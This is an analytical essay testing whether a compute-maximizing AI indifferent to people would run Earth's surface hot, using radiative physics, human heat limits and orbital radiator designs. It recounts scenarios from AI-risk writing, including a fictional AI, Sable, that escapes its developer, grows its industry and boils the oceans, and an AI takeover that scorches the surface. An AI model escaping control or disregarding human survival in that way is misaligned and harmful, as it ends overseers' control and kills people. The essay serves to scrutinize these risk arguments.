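# Would a compute-maximizing AI run Earth's surface hot?

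## The argument and what it assumes

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A planet loses heat almost entirely by radiating it into space as infrared light, and a hotter surface radiates more. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence infer from this that a very capable AI that pursued as much computing as possible, and did not care about people, would let Earth grow much hotter than people can survive, because a hot planet could support more working machinery than a cool one.

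Those who make the argument usually give it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has six premises.

1. Heat removal comes to limit computing on Earth. Energy is plentiful, and the surface available to shed heat sets the throughput, which is the number of computing operations completed per second. Computing in this condition is area-limited.
2. Hotter surfaces shed more heat. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal black surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.
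3. The machines can work hot, or other equipment can keep them cool while their surroundings are hot.
4. The extra heat shed outweighs any loss of efficiency, such as the additional power that hot chips or their refrigeration would consume.
5. Computing on Earth is worth having compared with the alternatives, chiefly computing in space.
6. The AI gives human survival no weight, for or against. An AI of this kind is an indifferent optimizer.

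Most of these assumptions concern physics and engineering, so a reader can check them without holding any view about AI. But the conclusion depends on all of them. If the energy supply runs short while there is still room to shed heat, energy limits computing and a hotter surface gains the AI nothing. The AI might even do better to cool its machines, since the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit of information (the Landauer limit) is lower at lower temperatures. And even if a hot Earth could compute more than a cool one, the AI would have little reason to heat the planet if a few months' work in orbit would provide far more capacity than either.

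### Who has made it

The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Part of the book is a story about an AI named Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it and later redesigns itself into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. According to SuperSummary's commercial study guide to the book, Sable builds molecular factories that may double in number as often as once an hour, and designs advanced fusion reactors. As the reactors multiply, getting rid of their heat becomes the limiting factor. Sable lets Earth's temperature climb and boils the oceans as coolant, which permits a burst of power generation. The book's official online supplement discusses this step in *Why did you write the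 ending in the way that you did?*, under the entry "Boiling the oceans as coolant". The entry refers to the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and his term "ecophagy", which means the consumption of an ecosystem by self-replicating machines.

In this story, the reactors heat the planet, but Sable's processors are reversible quantum computers that run at temperatures below that of space, so they must be kept cold while their surroundings heat up. The story also uses the oceans to absorb heat. Warming and boiling water stores heat but does not by itself remove it from Earth, as steady radiation does. Bringing the oceans to 100 °C and turning them to steam would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, roughly a thousand years' worth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, but an AI can use this store only once. After that, the planet has to radiate whatever heat the reactors produce. The six premises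 describe this lasting condition more than the initial burst.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction does not depend on the argument from heat, and they do not predict that the oceans will boil. In the book's coda, they call the details of the story speculative and commit only to its ending. They think a superintelligence would probably kill people deliberately, and the passage on heat covers the case where it does not. In a line that SuperSummary quotes, they suppose that survivors are "left alive to die of the side effects". These include heat, solar collectors that destroy crops, and a swarm of solar panels around the Sun that blocks its light. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources.

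*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another page of the supplement, argues that even an AI with purely digital aims would need matter and energy, for cooling its processors among other things. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that using local resources would save time. Extra energy now could speed up the AI's thinking, design work or probes, and probes that leave sooner or travel faster can reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. This is the main support for the premise that computing on Earth is worthwhile, but it depends on how much time the local energy saves, which the argument about distant galaxies does not establish.

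A second statement comes from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* responds to the view that some people in remote places would outlive even a catastrophic AI takeover. It argues that an AI in control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, and that the conditions most useful to its projects are unlikely to be fit for people. The AI might cover the surface with data centres, power plants and factories and scorch it with waste heat. It might also cool the environment close to absolute zero for efficient computing, or take the planets apart for raw materials. This conclusion requires only that the best temperature for the machines be above or below the narrow range that suits human bodies, while the argument from heat makes the stronger claim that it is well above that range.

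### Waste heat and Earth's energy balance

Energy ends up as waste heat after it is used, which must either leave the planet or warm it. Temperatures in this subject are usually given in kelvin (K). One kelvin is the same size as one Celsius degree, but the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Water freezes at 273 K and boils at 373 K at sea-level pressure. Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C.

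Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night and over the whole globe. Clouds, ice and land reflect some 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the rest, about 240 watts per square metre. In a steady climate, the same amount leaves the top of the atmosphere as infrared radiation. If fusion plants released a further 100 watts per square metre, the surface and air would warm and radiate more until the outgoing infrared reached 340 watts per square metre (240 from absorbed sunlight plus 100 from fusion). How many degrees of warming that takes depends on how radiation increases with temperature and on how the atmosphere affects infrared on its way out.

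Human industry is nowhere near this. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put present energy demand at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That averages 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the globe, about one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. Present global warming comes mainly from greenhouse gases, which impede outgoing infrared, and hardly at all from the heat of engines and power stations.

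How much an AI would heat the surface depends on the source of its energy as well as the amount. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have heated the ground anyway. Dark panels can add heat by absorbing light that Earth now reflects, but even a perfectly black planet would absorb only 100 watts per square metre more than Earth does now. To heat the surface further, an AI would need energy that does not fall on Earth as sunlight: nuclear fission, fusion, or power collected in space and beamed down.

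Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds 15.8 × 10¹² exajoules. That could power an industry using 22,000 times as much energy as humanity does today for about a million years. If such reactors are possible and an AI can build enough of them, the premise that heat will limit computing before fuel does looks sound. The premise is less secure for an AI that has only sunlight and uranium.

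### Heat as a harm and heat as a means

The figure of 22,000 comes from the same paper. Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at Blue Origin, a rocket company, and they ask how long energy demand can grow exponentially before it meets one physical ceiling or another. One of the ceilings, which they name the Kelvin Limit, is the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 373 K. For steady growth at a rate *r* per year, the time to reach it is *k/r*, with

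*k* = ln [ (*P*/*D*) × ((*T*₂/*T*₀)⁴ − 1) ],

where *P* is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, *D* is present energy demand, *T*₀ is the starting temperature and *T*₂ is 373 K. They obtain *k* = 10, which means demand about 22,000 times today's. At 1% growth a year that lies a thousand years off. At 15%, the recent growth rate of electricity use by AI, it is 67 years away. On the same assumptions demand passes all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 61 years and exhausts the deuterium after about 147, so heat becomes a problem decades before fusion fuel does.

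The date is less reliable than the order of events. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the 15% growth rate to all human energy use, although by their own figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At that rate, AI alone would need at least another 28 years to reach the energy use at which their calculation starts. Their *k* also corresponds to a starting temperature of about 255 K, which is Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K gives 62 years instead of 67, a small change because the formula is logarithmic. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, argues that 67 years is an upper bound, since Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before its surface reached 373 K.

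All of this work treats the heat as something to avoid. Nachtrieb and Smith describe the boiling point as a wall, and propose collecting solar energy in space to grow beyond Earth's limits. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), which models how fast AI could produce knowledge, lists the planet's ability to dissipate heat among the barriers that would slow this production. It says carbon-free power would bring only temporary relief, because further expansion would keep heating the atmosphere.

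Zhu and Zhu (2026) build a heat budget for the whole economy in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. They start with the rate at which humanity releases heat today, subtract the heat AI saves by making industry, transport and institutions more efficient, and add the heat the AI hardware gives off. They expect irreversible ecological collapse if the total exceeds a certain ceiling. At first, the savings exceed the hardware's heat. In their example, computing the best weather routes for the world's large cargo ships takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and saves tens of thousands of tons of fuel. Later, the hardware's heat overtakes the savings if nothing restrains its growth.

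Of Zhu and Zhu's four futures, the accelerationist one is closest to the argument about a hot Earth. In that future, any unused room beneath the ceiling on heat release counts as wasted computing capacity, and heat release is pushed as near to the ceiling as possible. Even so, growth stops short of ecological collapse. Zhu and Zhu write as though Earth were already radiating nearly as much heat as it can. That may be roughly true if the biosphere is to survive, but the radiation law sets no such maximum, because a warmer surface emits more. An AI indifferent to the biosphere would have no reason to stop where the biosphere fails. It could shed more heat by letting the surface warm, until its own equipment failed or further warming lost it more computing than it gained.

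### How much heat people can stand

Humans reach their limit at temperatures that most machines can tolerate. That limit is usually given as a wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air moving past it. This reading shows how far evaporation can cool a surface, and so how well sweating works. It can be 20 degrees or more below the ordinary air temperature when the air is dry, and the two are equal at 100% humidity.

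In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed a theoretical limit for human survival at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. A resting body produces around 100 watts of heat and holds its core near 37 °C, and its skin must be at about 35 °C or below to shed that heat. When the wet-bulb temperature exceeds 35 °C, even a naked, soaked person in a strong wind cannot keep their skin that cool, and their core temperature rises until they die. Sherwood and Huber calculated that some regions would start to exceed this limit if the global average temperature rose by about 7 °C. With a rise of 11 to 12 °C, those regions would include most of the places where people now live.

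Experiments have since put the limit lower for many conditions. In a 2022 study at Pennsylvania State University, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues placed 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 34 in a climate chamber. The volunteers did light work comparable to basic daily tasks while the researchers raised the heat or humidity in steps and watched for the point at which core temperature began to climb. In humid air at 36 to 40 °C, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6 °C. In hotter, drier air, it happened at wet-bulb temperatures of 25 to 28 °C, because the body took in heat from the air faster than sweat could remove it. Every volunteer's core temperature began to climb before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35 °C.

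A rising core temperature is not immediately fatal, and the steps in such tests are short, so Robert Meade and colleagues at the University of Ottawa checked the method in 2025 with longer exposures. They first found the limit for 12 volunteers by raising the humidity in steps, then brought them back for sessions of up to nine hours above and below it. Just above the limit, in air at 42 °C and 57% humidity (a wet-bulb temperature of roughly 34 °C), core temperature kept rising and many of the volunteers could not finish. This wet-bulb temperature is closer to Sherwood and Huber's limit than to Vecellio's, and differences in exertion probably account for part of the gap. Older and sick people reach their limits sooner than the healthy young adults who volunteer for chamber studies.

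All these limits apply to people without artificial cooling. Air-conditioned shelters would keep some people alive while their power and food lasted, which might not be long if the AI controlled both. An AI could make most of the inhabited world lethal for everyone else with far less warming than Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Warming of 12 °C would put the average surface temperature at about 300 K, more than 70 degrees cooler than the boiling oceans in their story.

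## How much more heat a hotter surface radiates

The premise that hotter surfaces radiate more heat is the best established of the six. Josef Stefan inferred the law behind it from measurements in 1879, and Ludwig Boltzmann derived it from thermodynamics five years later. We still need to work out how much more heat an AI could shed by letting Earth warm. Spacecraft lose almost all their heat by radiation, so they give some idea of how close real equipment comes to the theoretical maximum.

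### The fourth-power law

An ideal black surface absorbs all the light that falls on it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of such a surface radiates

*q* = σ*T*⁴

watts, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A real surface radiates a fraction of this amount, and that fraction is its emissivity. Polished metal has an emissivity below 0.1, while water and most paints come in above 0.9, so a good radiator (a surface whose job is to send heat away as infrared light) needs nothing more exotic than a suitable coating.

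Emissivity varies with wavelength. A surface that emits well at a given wavelength also absorbs well at that wavelength, but sunlight has much shorter wavelengths than the infrared that warm objects emit. White paint can therefore reflect most sunlight and still radiate heat almost as well as a black surface.

The temperature has to be in kelvin because temperature in the law is measured from absolute zero, where radiation stops. Going from 27 °C to 327 °C doubles the temperature from 300 to 600 kelvin, so the radiated heat rises 2⁴ = 16 times, from 459 to 7,348 watts per square metre. Using the Celsius figures would wrongly give a rise of more than 20,000 times, because 327 is about twelve times 27.

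A 1% rise in temperature gives about 4% more radiation. One extra degree adds 5.4 watts per square metre at Earth's present average of 288 K, and 49 watts at 600 K.

### The room left for machines

We can use the law to estimate how much heat machines could release if we treat Earth as an airless black ball with a uniform temperature and its actual surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The ball would have to radiate the 240 watts per square metre it absorbs from the Sun as well as any heat from machines. The table therefore subtracts the absorbed sunlight from the total radiated and compares the remainder with humanity's present energy use of about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

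| Surface temperature | Radiated per square metre | Radiated by the whole surface | Left for machine heat | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 K (15 °C) | 390 W | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ W | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ W | 3,800 |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 1,098 W | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ W | 22,000 |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 3,544 W | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ W | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ W | 84,000 |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 7,348 W | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ W | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ W | 180,000 |
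| 800 K (527 °C) | 23,200 W | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ W | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ W | 590,000 |

The figure for 373 K matches Nachtrieb and Smith's 22,000 because their calculation also leaves out the effect of air at the higher temperature. A surface at 600 K (about the melting point of lead) can radiate eight times as much machine heat as one at 373 K, and a surface at 800 K can radiate 27 times as much.

These figures are upper limits, as the first row shows. Earth has no spare capacity to shed heat at 288 K, because only 240 of the 390 watts that each square meter of the surface radiates escape through the atmosphere. The table also measures heat rather than computing, so if hotter machines use more energy per operation, throughput will grow by less than the last column shows.

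At the cooler end, the allowance grows faster than the fourth power of temperature, because absorbed sunlight uses up the same 240 watts at any temperature. Between 288 K and 373 K, radiation rises 2.8 times and the allowance rises 5.7 times. An AI with its own energy source could also free up those 240 watts by reflecting the sunlight. On the airless ball, this would multiply the allowance by 2.6 at 288 K but add only 1% at 800 K. An AI that needed a modest increase could therefore get it from mirrors or white paint, and would need a hotter surface only for much larger increases.

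Some of the surface could be hotter than the rest. Radiators at 600 K covering about 5% of the planet would emit as much heat as Earth's whole surface does at 288 K, although in air they would also warm their surroundings.

### What the simple law leaves out

The law gives the heat that leaves a surface, but some of that heat may land on a nearby surface. Two hot plates that face each other radiate mostly onto each other and lose only the heat that escapes past their edges. Engineers account for this with a view factor, roughly the share of a radiator's emission that reaches open space.

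Folding a planet's surface therefore does not help much. An AI could cover the continents with radiator towers and greatly increase the area of hot metal, but each tower would absorb most of what its neighbours emitted. The towers could radiate no more heat to space than a smooth black surface stretched over their tops at the same temperature. Doubling the area of that outer surface would require radiators about 2,600 kilometres above the ground. An AI that builds only on the ground would therefore depend mainly on temperature to radiate more, and heating the surface from 288 K to about 343 K would double the radiation.

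Closely spaced fins, like those on a car radiator, have the same weakness: they work when air flows between them and carries the heat away, but in a vacuum they would mostly radiate at one another. Even a single flat fin radiates less than it would if it were all as hot as its base, because it gets cooler towards the tip. If the base is at 350 K and the tip at 300 K, the tip emits only 54% as much per square metre as the base. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), a preliminary design for small computing satellites strung along a cable, reduces this temperature drop by attaching graphite fins to thin aluminium water tubes, because graphite conducts heat well enough to spread it across the panel.

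The radiator must also be cooler than the machine for heat to flow to it, unless a heat pump raises the temperature along the way. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists temperature drops across the packaging around the chip, the cold plate attached to it, the coolant loop, and the radiator panel. Suppose a chip can run at 90 °C and these drops add up to 25 degrees. The radiator is then at 65 °C and emits a quarter less heat than it would at 90 °C.

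### Radiators in orbit

Outer space, at about 2.7 K, helps cool a spacecraft mainly because it radiates almost nothing back, about three millionths of a watt per square metre. The Sun and Earth radiate far more heat onto the spacecraft. *Predictions of Freeze and Thaw Processes of International Space Station* (1996) puts the effective temperature of the surroundings of the station's radiators between −112 °C and 116 °C, depending on the orbit and the station's orientation. At the upper end of that range, a radiator at room temperature would gain heat.

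The station's main cooling system can shed 70 kilowatts. According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), it has six radiators, each 23.3 by 3.4 metres and weighing 1,123 kilograms. Together they have about 475 square metres of panel and weigh 6.7 tonnes, or 96 kilograms per kilowatt of cooling. Each square metre of panel sheds only about 147 watts from both faces combined.

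The panels shed so little heat partly because they have to run cold for the people living on board. One of the station's water loops serves the equipment that cools the cabin air and runs at 4 °C. It passes its heat to ammonia supplied at 2.8 °C, so the panels that cool the ammonia must be colder still. NASA aims for −40 °C at the radiator outlet. Motors turn the panels edge-on to the Sun in daylight and face-on to Earth during the night part of the orbit, which keeps them cold enough to shed heat without freezing the ammonia.

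A satellite that carries only computers can use much warmer radiators. In Turyshev's main example, a satellite with one megawatt of computing has to shed 1.25 megawatts of heat, and its radiator runs at 350 K, or 77 °C. An ideal black surface at that temperature would emit 851 watts per square metre. An emissivity of 0.90 and a view factor of 0.85 reduce this to 651 watts. The panel also absorbs 150 watts per square metre from its surroundings, which leaves about 500. The satellite needs 2,500 square metres of radiating surface, which would weigh 12.5 tonnes at an assumed 5 kilograms per square metre.

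This comes to 10 kilograms per kilowatt of heat, about a tenth of the space station's figure. Most of the improvement comes from each square metre shedding more heat, and only a little from lighter panels. Five kilograms per square metre is a reasonable assumption. The station's panels weigh about 14 kilograms per square metre, or 7 if both faces count as radiating surface, and *Design and Performance of Space Station Photovoltaic Radiators* gives 7.8 for an earlier station design.

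By the same formula, the satellite would need about 6,200 square metres of panel at 300 K and 1,300 at 400 K. The area falls by a factor of 4.8, although emission rises only 3.2 times, because the absorbed 150 watts offset a smaller share of a hotter panel's output.

The companies that want to build such satellites have published less about their radiators. Google's Project Suncatcher is a research effort to put the company's AI chips in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with 81 satellites flying in formation, with close neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The paper proposes cooling the chips with heat pipes and radiators at "nominal temperatures", and it leaves thermal management to later stages of the project. It also notes that satellites in some denser formations could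 block one another's outgoing infrared, the same problem as with the radiator towers.

Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build very large orbital data centres, assumes a cooler radiator. Its white paper, *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), calculates that a black plate one metre square at 20 °C radiates 838 watts from its two faces. That is about three times the electricity that a solar panel of the same size generates, so the paper concludes that the radiators can be less than half the size of the solar arrays. At 838 watts per square metre, Starcloud's proposed five-gigawatt data centre, which has a solar array four kilometres on a side, would need about 6 square kilometres of radiator. At 350 K, it would need about 3 square kilometres.

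The calculation is correct for a plate in the dark, but Feilden and colleagues suggest placing the radiators in line with the solar arrays, with one face in sunlight. Direct sunlight at Earth's distance delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, more than the plate emits, so the sunlit face needs a coating that reflects most of the light for years. If the coating absorbed a tenth of the sunlight, the radiator would lose about 16% of its capacity.

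Philip Johnston of Starcloud later claimed that the company had built a radiator with a tenth of the mass per watt of the space station's radiators and tested it in a vacuum chamber, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Data Centers Are Drinking Your Water*. That would be about 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim, but it agrees with Turyshev's estimate for a panel at 77 °C and is physically unsurprising.

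SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts and a peak of 150 for AI1, the company's first satellite designed for AI computing. Tom's Hardware compares this to a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 processors. The radiator system covers 110 square metres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026), so each square metre has to shed about 1,090 watts on average, seven times as much as on the space station.

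The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives a rough idea of how hot that radiator must be. If 110 square metres is the area of the panel and both faces radiate with an emissivity of 0.9, the panel would average 48 °C with nothing shining on it, or about 83 °C with Turyshev's allowances for blocked views and absorbed heat. If 110 square metres is the combined area of both faces, the panel would have to be about 109 °C even in ideal surroundings, which is hotter than most processors run. The first reading is more likely, but even then the chips would have little margin below their maximum temperature if Turyshev's allowances are right.

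SpaceX's figure for mass is harder to accept. SpaceX quotes 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite, while Turyshev calculates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. His radiator alone would have nearly as much mass per kilowatt as SpaceX quotes for the whole satellite. Quartz (2026) reports that AI1's radiator has spare pumping loops and micrometeoroid shielding, both of which add mass.

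SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing, according to a public notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). A million AI1s would shed about 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts of heat, which is well under 1% of humanity's present energy use and tiny compared with the figures in the table above.

### Why the radiators are not hotter still

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a hot, two-sided radiator as the usual choice in current work, because it is smaller and lighter. A smaller radiator should also be punctured less often. In Turyshev's model, the expected number of punctures from debris and micrometeoroids is proportional to the exposed area, and large radiators need extra valves and separate sections so that one hole does not disable the cooling.

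None of these designs comes near 500 K. Turyshev considers radiators between 300 and 400 K, and the chips set the limit. A radiator at 350 K is already at 77 °C, and the chip has to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow between them. To run efficiently and last, high-performance processors need to stay well below the temperature that would destroy them. Hotter chips also lose more power to leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are switched off. A designer can reduce the temperature difference between chip and radiator by pumping coolant faster, but the power needed for pumping can rise faster than the flow, and that power also becomes heat.

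A chip is limited by its hottest spot, so its average temperature can be misleading. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) warns that AI processors can develop hotspots while the spacecraft as a whole is at a safe temperature. *Space-CIM* (2026), a simulation study from Iowa State University, found that when radiator capacity was limited, graphics processors, which keep the processor and its memory in separate pieces of silicon, developed severe hotspots and had to slow down. Chips that compute inside the memory were less affected, and their advantage over graphics processors was larger in space than on the ground.

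A designer can also accept a cooler radiator and make it bigger. The tethered satellites do this, at least in part. Their electronics run at about 80 °C, and each node sheds two kilowatts through a panel that measures two by three metres and weighs only about 5 kilograms. An ideal surface at 80 °C would emit 880 watts per square metre from each face, but the panel sheds a net 333 watts per square metre from both faces combined. The panel must therefore be much cooler than the electronics, or absorb a lot of heat from the Sun and Earth, or both.

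*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes spreading the chips across the whole solar array, which also serves as the radiator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect orbital computing to move towards such integrated designs eventually. The temperature of such a panel depends mainly on sunlight, because in a steady state it emits as much energy as it absorbs, whether or not that energy passes through a chip. A flat panel that faces the Sun, absorbs 90% of the light and radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 settles at about 331 K, or 58 °C. Adding a second panel beside it doubles the computing and leaves the first panel's temperature almost unchanged. An orbital builder can therefore keep adding capacity without making the panels much hotter, whereas a builder on the ground can do so only until radiators cover the planet.

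## What the atmosphere does to heat leaving the ground

The ground on Venus is at about 735 K. By the fourth-power law, each square metre of it emits about 16,500 watts, but only about 160 watts per square metre leave the planet. Earth loses more, 240 watts per square metre, even though its ground is almost 450 degrees cooler.

*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) reports that Venus's atmosphere is 96.5% carbon dioxide and has a surface pressure of 92 bars, compared with about 1 bar on Earth. At that pressure, carbon dioxide, helped by clouds and trace gases, absorbs nearly all the infrared that the ground emits. A gas also emits at the wavelengths it absorbs, so heat passes upwards through successively cooler layers of air. The radiation that reaches space comes from high, cold layers with little gas above them. An ideal black surface would emit 160 watts per square metre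 at only about 230 K.

The 160 watts matches the sunlight that Venus absorbs and is not a maximum. That amount is modest because bright clouds reflect most of the sunlight that arrives. The air determines how hot the ground must become for that much heat to escape. The important quantity for a hot Earth is how much more heat escapes with each degree of warming. An airless ball at 288 K would emit an extra 5.4 watts per square metre for each degree.

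### Why Earth's outgoing infrared rises in a straight line

Earth's surface emits 390 watts per square metre, and 240 escape to space. The difference is the greenhouse effect, most of which is caused by water vapour. Carbon dioxide absorbs strongly around 15 micrometres. *Stratospheric aerosol injection can weaken the carbon dioxide greenhouse effect* explains that, at these wavelengths, the gas replaces emission from the lower air with emission from the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up. Both gases absorb weakly between about 8 and 12 micrometres, a range called the infrared window. Ground at present temperatures emits most strongly near the middle of this range.

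Satellite measurements and calculations both show that outgoing infrared rises almost linearly with surface temperature over a range of 60 degrees or more. Koll and Cronin (2018), in *Earth's outgoing longwave radiation linear due to H₂O greenhouse effect*, explained why the relationship is nearly linear even though the radiation law is steeply curved. They modelled a single column of air and, according to MIT News' *How Earth sheds heat into space*, divided the infrared into about 350,000 narrow intervals.

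At wavelengths that water vapour absorbs strongly, warming adds almost nothing to the heat that escapes to space. Warmer air holds more vapour, so the layer that emits to space moves higher, where the air is about as cold as the previous layer was. The extra heat has to leave directly from the ground through the window, the range of wavelengths that vapour absorbs weakly. Warmer ground emits more in this range, but the added vapour narrows it. As a result, the heat escaping to space rises by nearly the same amount for each degree of warming over a wide range of temperatures.

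In global climate models, each kelvin of surface warming increases the infrared escaping to space under clear skies by an average of 1.9 watts per square metre, according to *Linearity of Outgoing Longwave Radiation*. The change varies widely by region. Over tropical oceans, warming can reduce the infrared that escapes, but larger increases in the drier subtropics offset this.

The heat escaping to space rises by about 2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, little more than a third of the rise for the airless ball. At that rate, machines would have to release about 24 watts per square metre, around 600 times humanity's present energy use, to cause the 12 °C of warming that would make most inhabited places lethal.

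### The ceiling on a wet planet

MIT News reports that the straight line no longer holds when the average surface temperature goes much beyond 300 K. Even in the window, water vapour has a weak background absorption called the continuum. Goldblatt and Watson attribute it mainly to collisions between water molecules, so the absorption grows with roughly the square of the vapour pressure.

*A spectroscopic theory for how mean rainfall changes with surface temperature* puts the continuum's optical depth, a measure of how much of a beam the air removes, at about 1 when the surface is at 300 K and about 3 at 320 K, in air at 70% humidity. Those 20 degrees of warming therefore cut the share of radiation that gets straight through the window from about 37% (a depth of 1) to about 5% (a depth of 3).

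After that, only infrared from the upper air reaches space, and the upper air stops warming. When vapour makes up most of the atmosphere, the temperature at each pressure follows the curve on which water condenses. Further heating at the ground evaporates more water, which adds steam at the bottom and lifts the layers above without changing the temperature at any given pressure. The emitting layer always has about the same mass of vapour above it, so its pressure and temperature stay the same however hot the ground becomes.

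George Simpson found this result in 1927 and considered it a paradox. Nakajima and colleagues worked out the physics in 1992, and climate scientists call the maximum the Simpson–Nakajima limit. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) calculated the limit with a detailed list of water's absorption lines and found it to be 282 watts per square metre. An ideal black surface would emit that much at 266 K, which is below the freezing point of water. In this calculation, the emitting layer stayed between 250 and 300 K for every surface temperature up to about 1,600 K.

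Calculations from the 1980s put the ceiling at 310 watts. Boer, Nicholls and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets*, cite later models with ceilings of 293 and 276 watts, the second of which holds for surfaces between 563 and 1,750 K. These figures differ by about 12%, which is close enough for a heat budget, since under the fourth-power law emission would rise more than ninetyfold over that temperature range.

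Earth would reach the ceiling well before its oceans boiled away. *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026) puts this at a surface temperature of about 325 K, when the air holds only 0.13 bar of vapour, enough water to cover the planet to a depth of 1.4 metres. Koll estimates that runaway heating starts at about 340 K. In *Differences in water vapor radiative transfer among 1D models* (2018), outgoing heat levels out between 340 and 360 K in three radiation models, and at 360 K it differs by 25 watts per square metre across the full set of models.

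### How much machine heat that leaves room for

The ceiling applies to absorbed sunlight and machine heat combined. Earth absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a ceiling of 282 to 310 leaves 42 to 70 for machines. Fusion plants releasing an average of 100 watts per square metre would therefore be too much for a wet Earth. Over the whole globe, the 42 to 70 watts per square metre add up to 2.1 to 3.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1,100 to 1,800 times present energy use. An airless Earth at 600 K could shed 180,000 times present energy use.

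This problem can also occur naturally. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) describes planets whose rock heats up as a star's gravity flexes it. Some of these planets would stay below the ceiling with starlight alone but cross it when the internal heat is added. Heat from reactors would count toward the ceiling in the same way.

The limit on machine heat may be lower than 42 watts per square metre, since wetter air absorbs more sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues modelled low clouds as a brighter surface and allowed for air that is not fully humid. In their model, outgoing infrared exceeded absorbed sunlight by at most 24 watts with preindustrial greenhouse gases, and by at most 18 with the gases of a high-emissions scenario for 2100. They calculated that with a pure steam atmosphere and no clouds, Earth would absorb 294 watts of sunlight, 12 more than it could emit. Such a planet could not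 shed any heat from machines unless clouds or mirrors reflected some of the sunlight.

If the total heat input stays above the ceiling, the surface keeps warming. According to Goldblatt and Watson, the oceans would not all boil at 100 °C, because the steam adds to the pressure and raises the boiling point. Some liquid can remain until 647 K, beyond which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Outgoing heat matches the input again only when the surface reaches about 1,600 K (about 1,400 K in older calculations), a temperature at which few machines could work. The lower air is then hot enough to emit strongly at wavelengths around 4 micrometres, where water vapour also absorbs weakly, so outgoing infrared can rise again.

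The oceans would delay this outcome by only about 33 years if an AI released 3.6 × 10¹⁸ watts, the amount an airless Earth could radiate at 600 K. During that time, nearly all of the heat would go into warming and evaporating seawater.

### How firm the ceiling is

Nobody has observed an Earth-like planet crossing the ceiling, so estimates of its exact value come from models. The greatest uncertainties are about clouds and dry air. Low clouds mostly reflect sunlight, so more of them would leave more room for machine heat. High clouds mostly trap infrared, so more of them would leave less. Goldblatt and Watson say they do not know how either type would change in a very hot climate.

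Dry air raises the threshold for a runaway greenhouse. One-dimensional models usually assume humid air everywhere, but real circulation creates dry regions that radiate more heat to space. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) compares two versions of one French climate model. The runaway begins when the sunlight arriving at the planet reaches about 1,420 watts per square metre in the one-dimensional version and about 1,500 in the three-dimensional version. Earth now receives 1,361. The difference is useful to an AI, but it adds only tens of watts per square metre, compared with the thousands expected from the fourth-power law.

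Boer and colleagues found an exception to the ceiling on outgoing infrared. They modelled atmospheres of steam, carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, hydrogen, methane and nitrogen in chemical equilibrium with an ocean of magma, and the infrared did not level off. This is evidence that the ceiling does not apply to all rocky planets. The exception would be of little use to an AI on Earth because it would have to melt the surface first.

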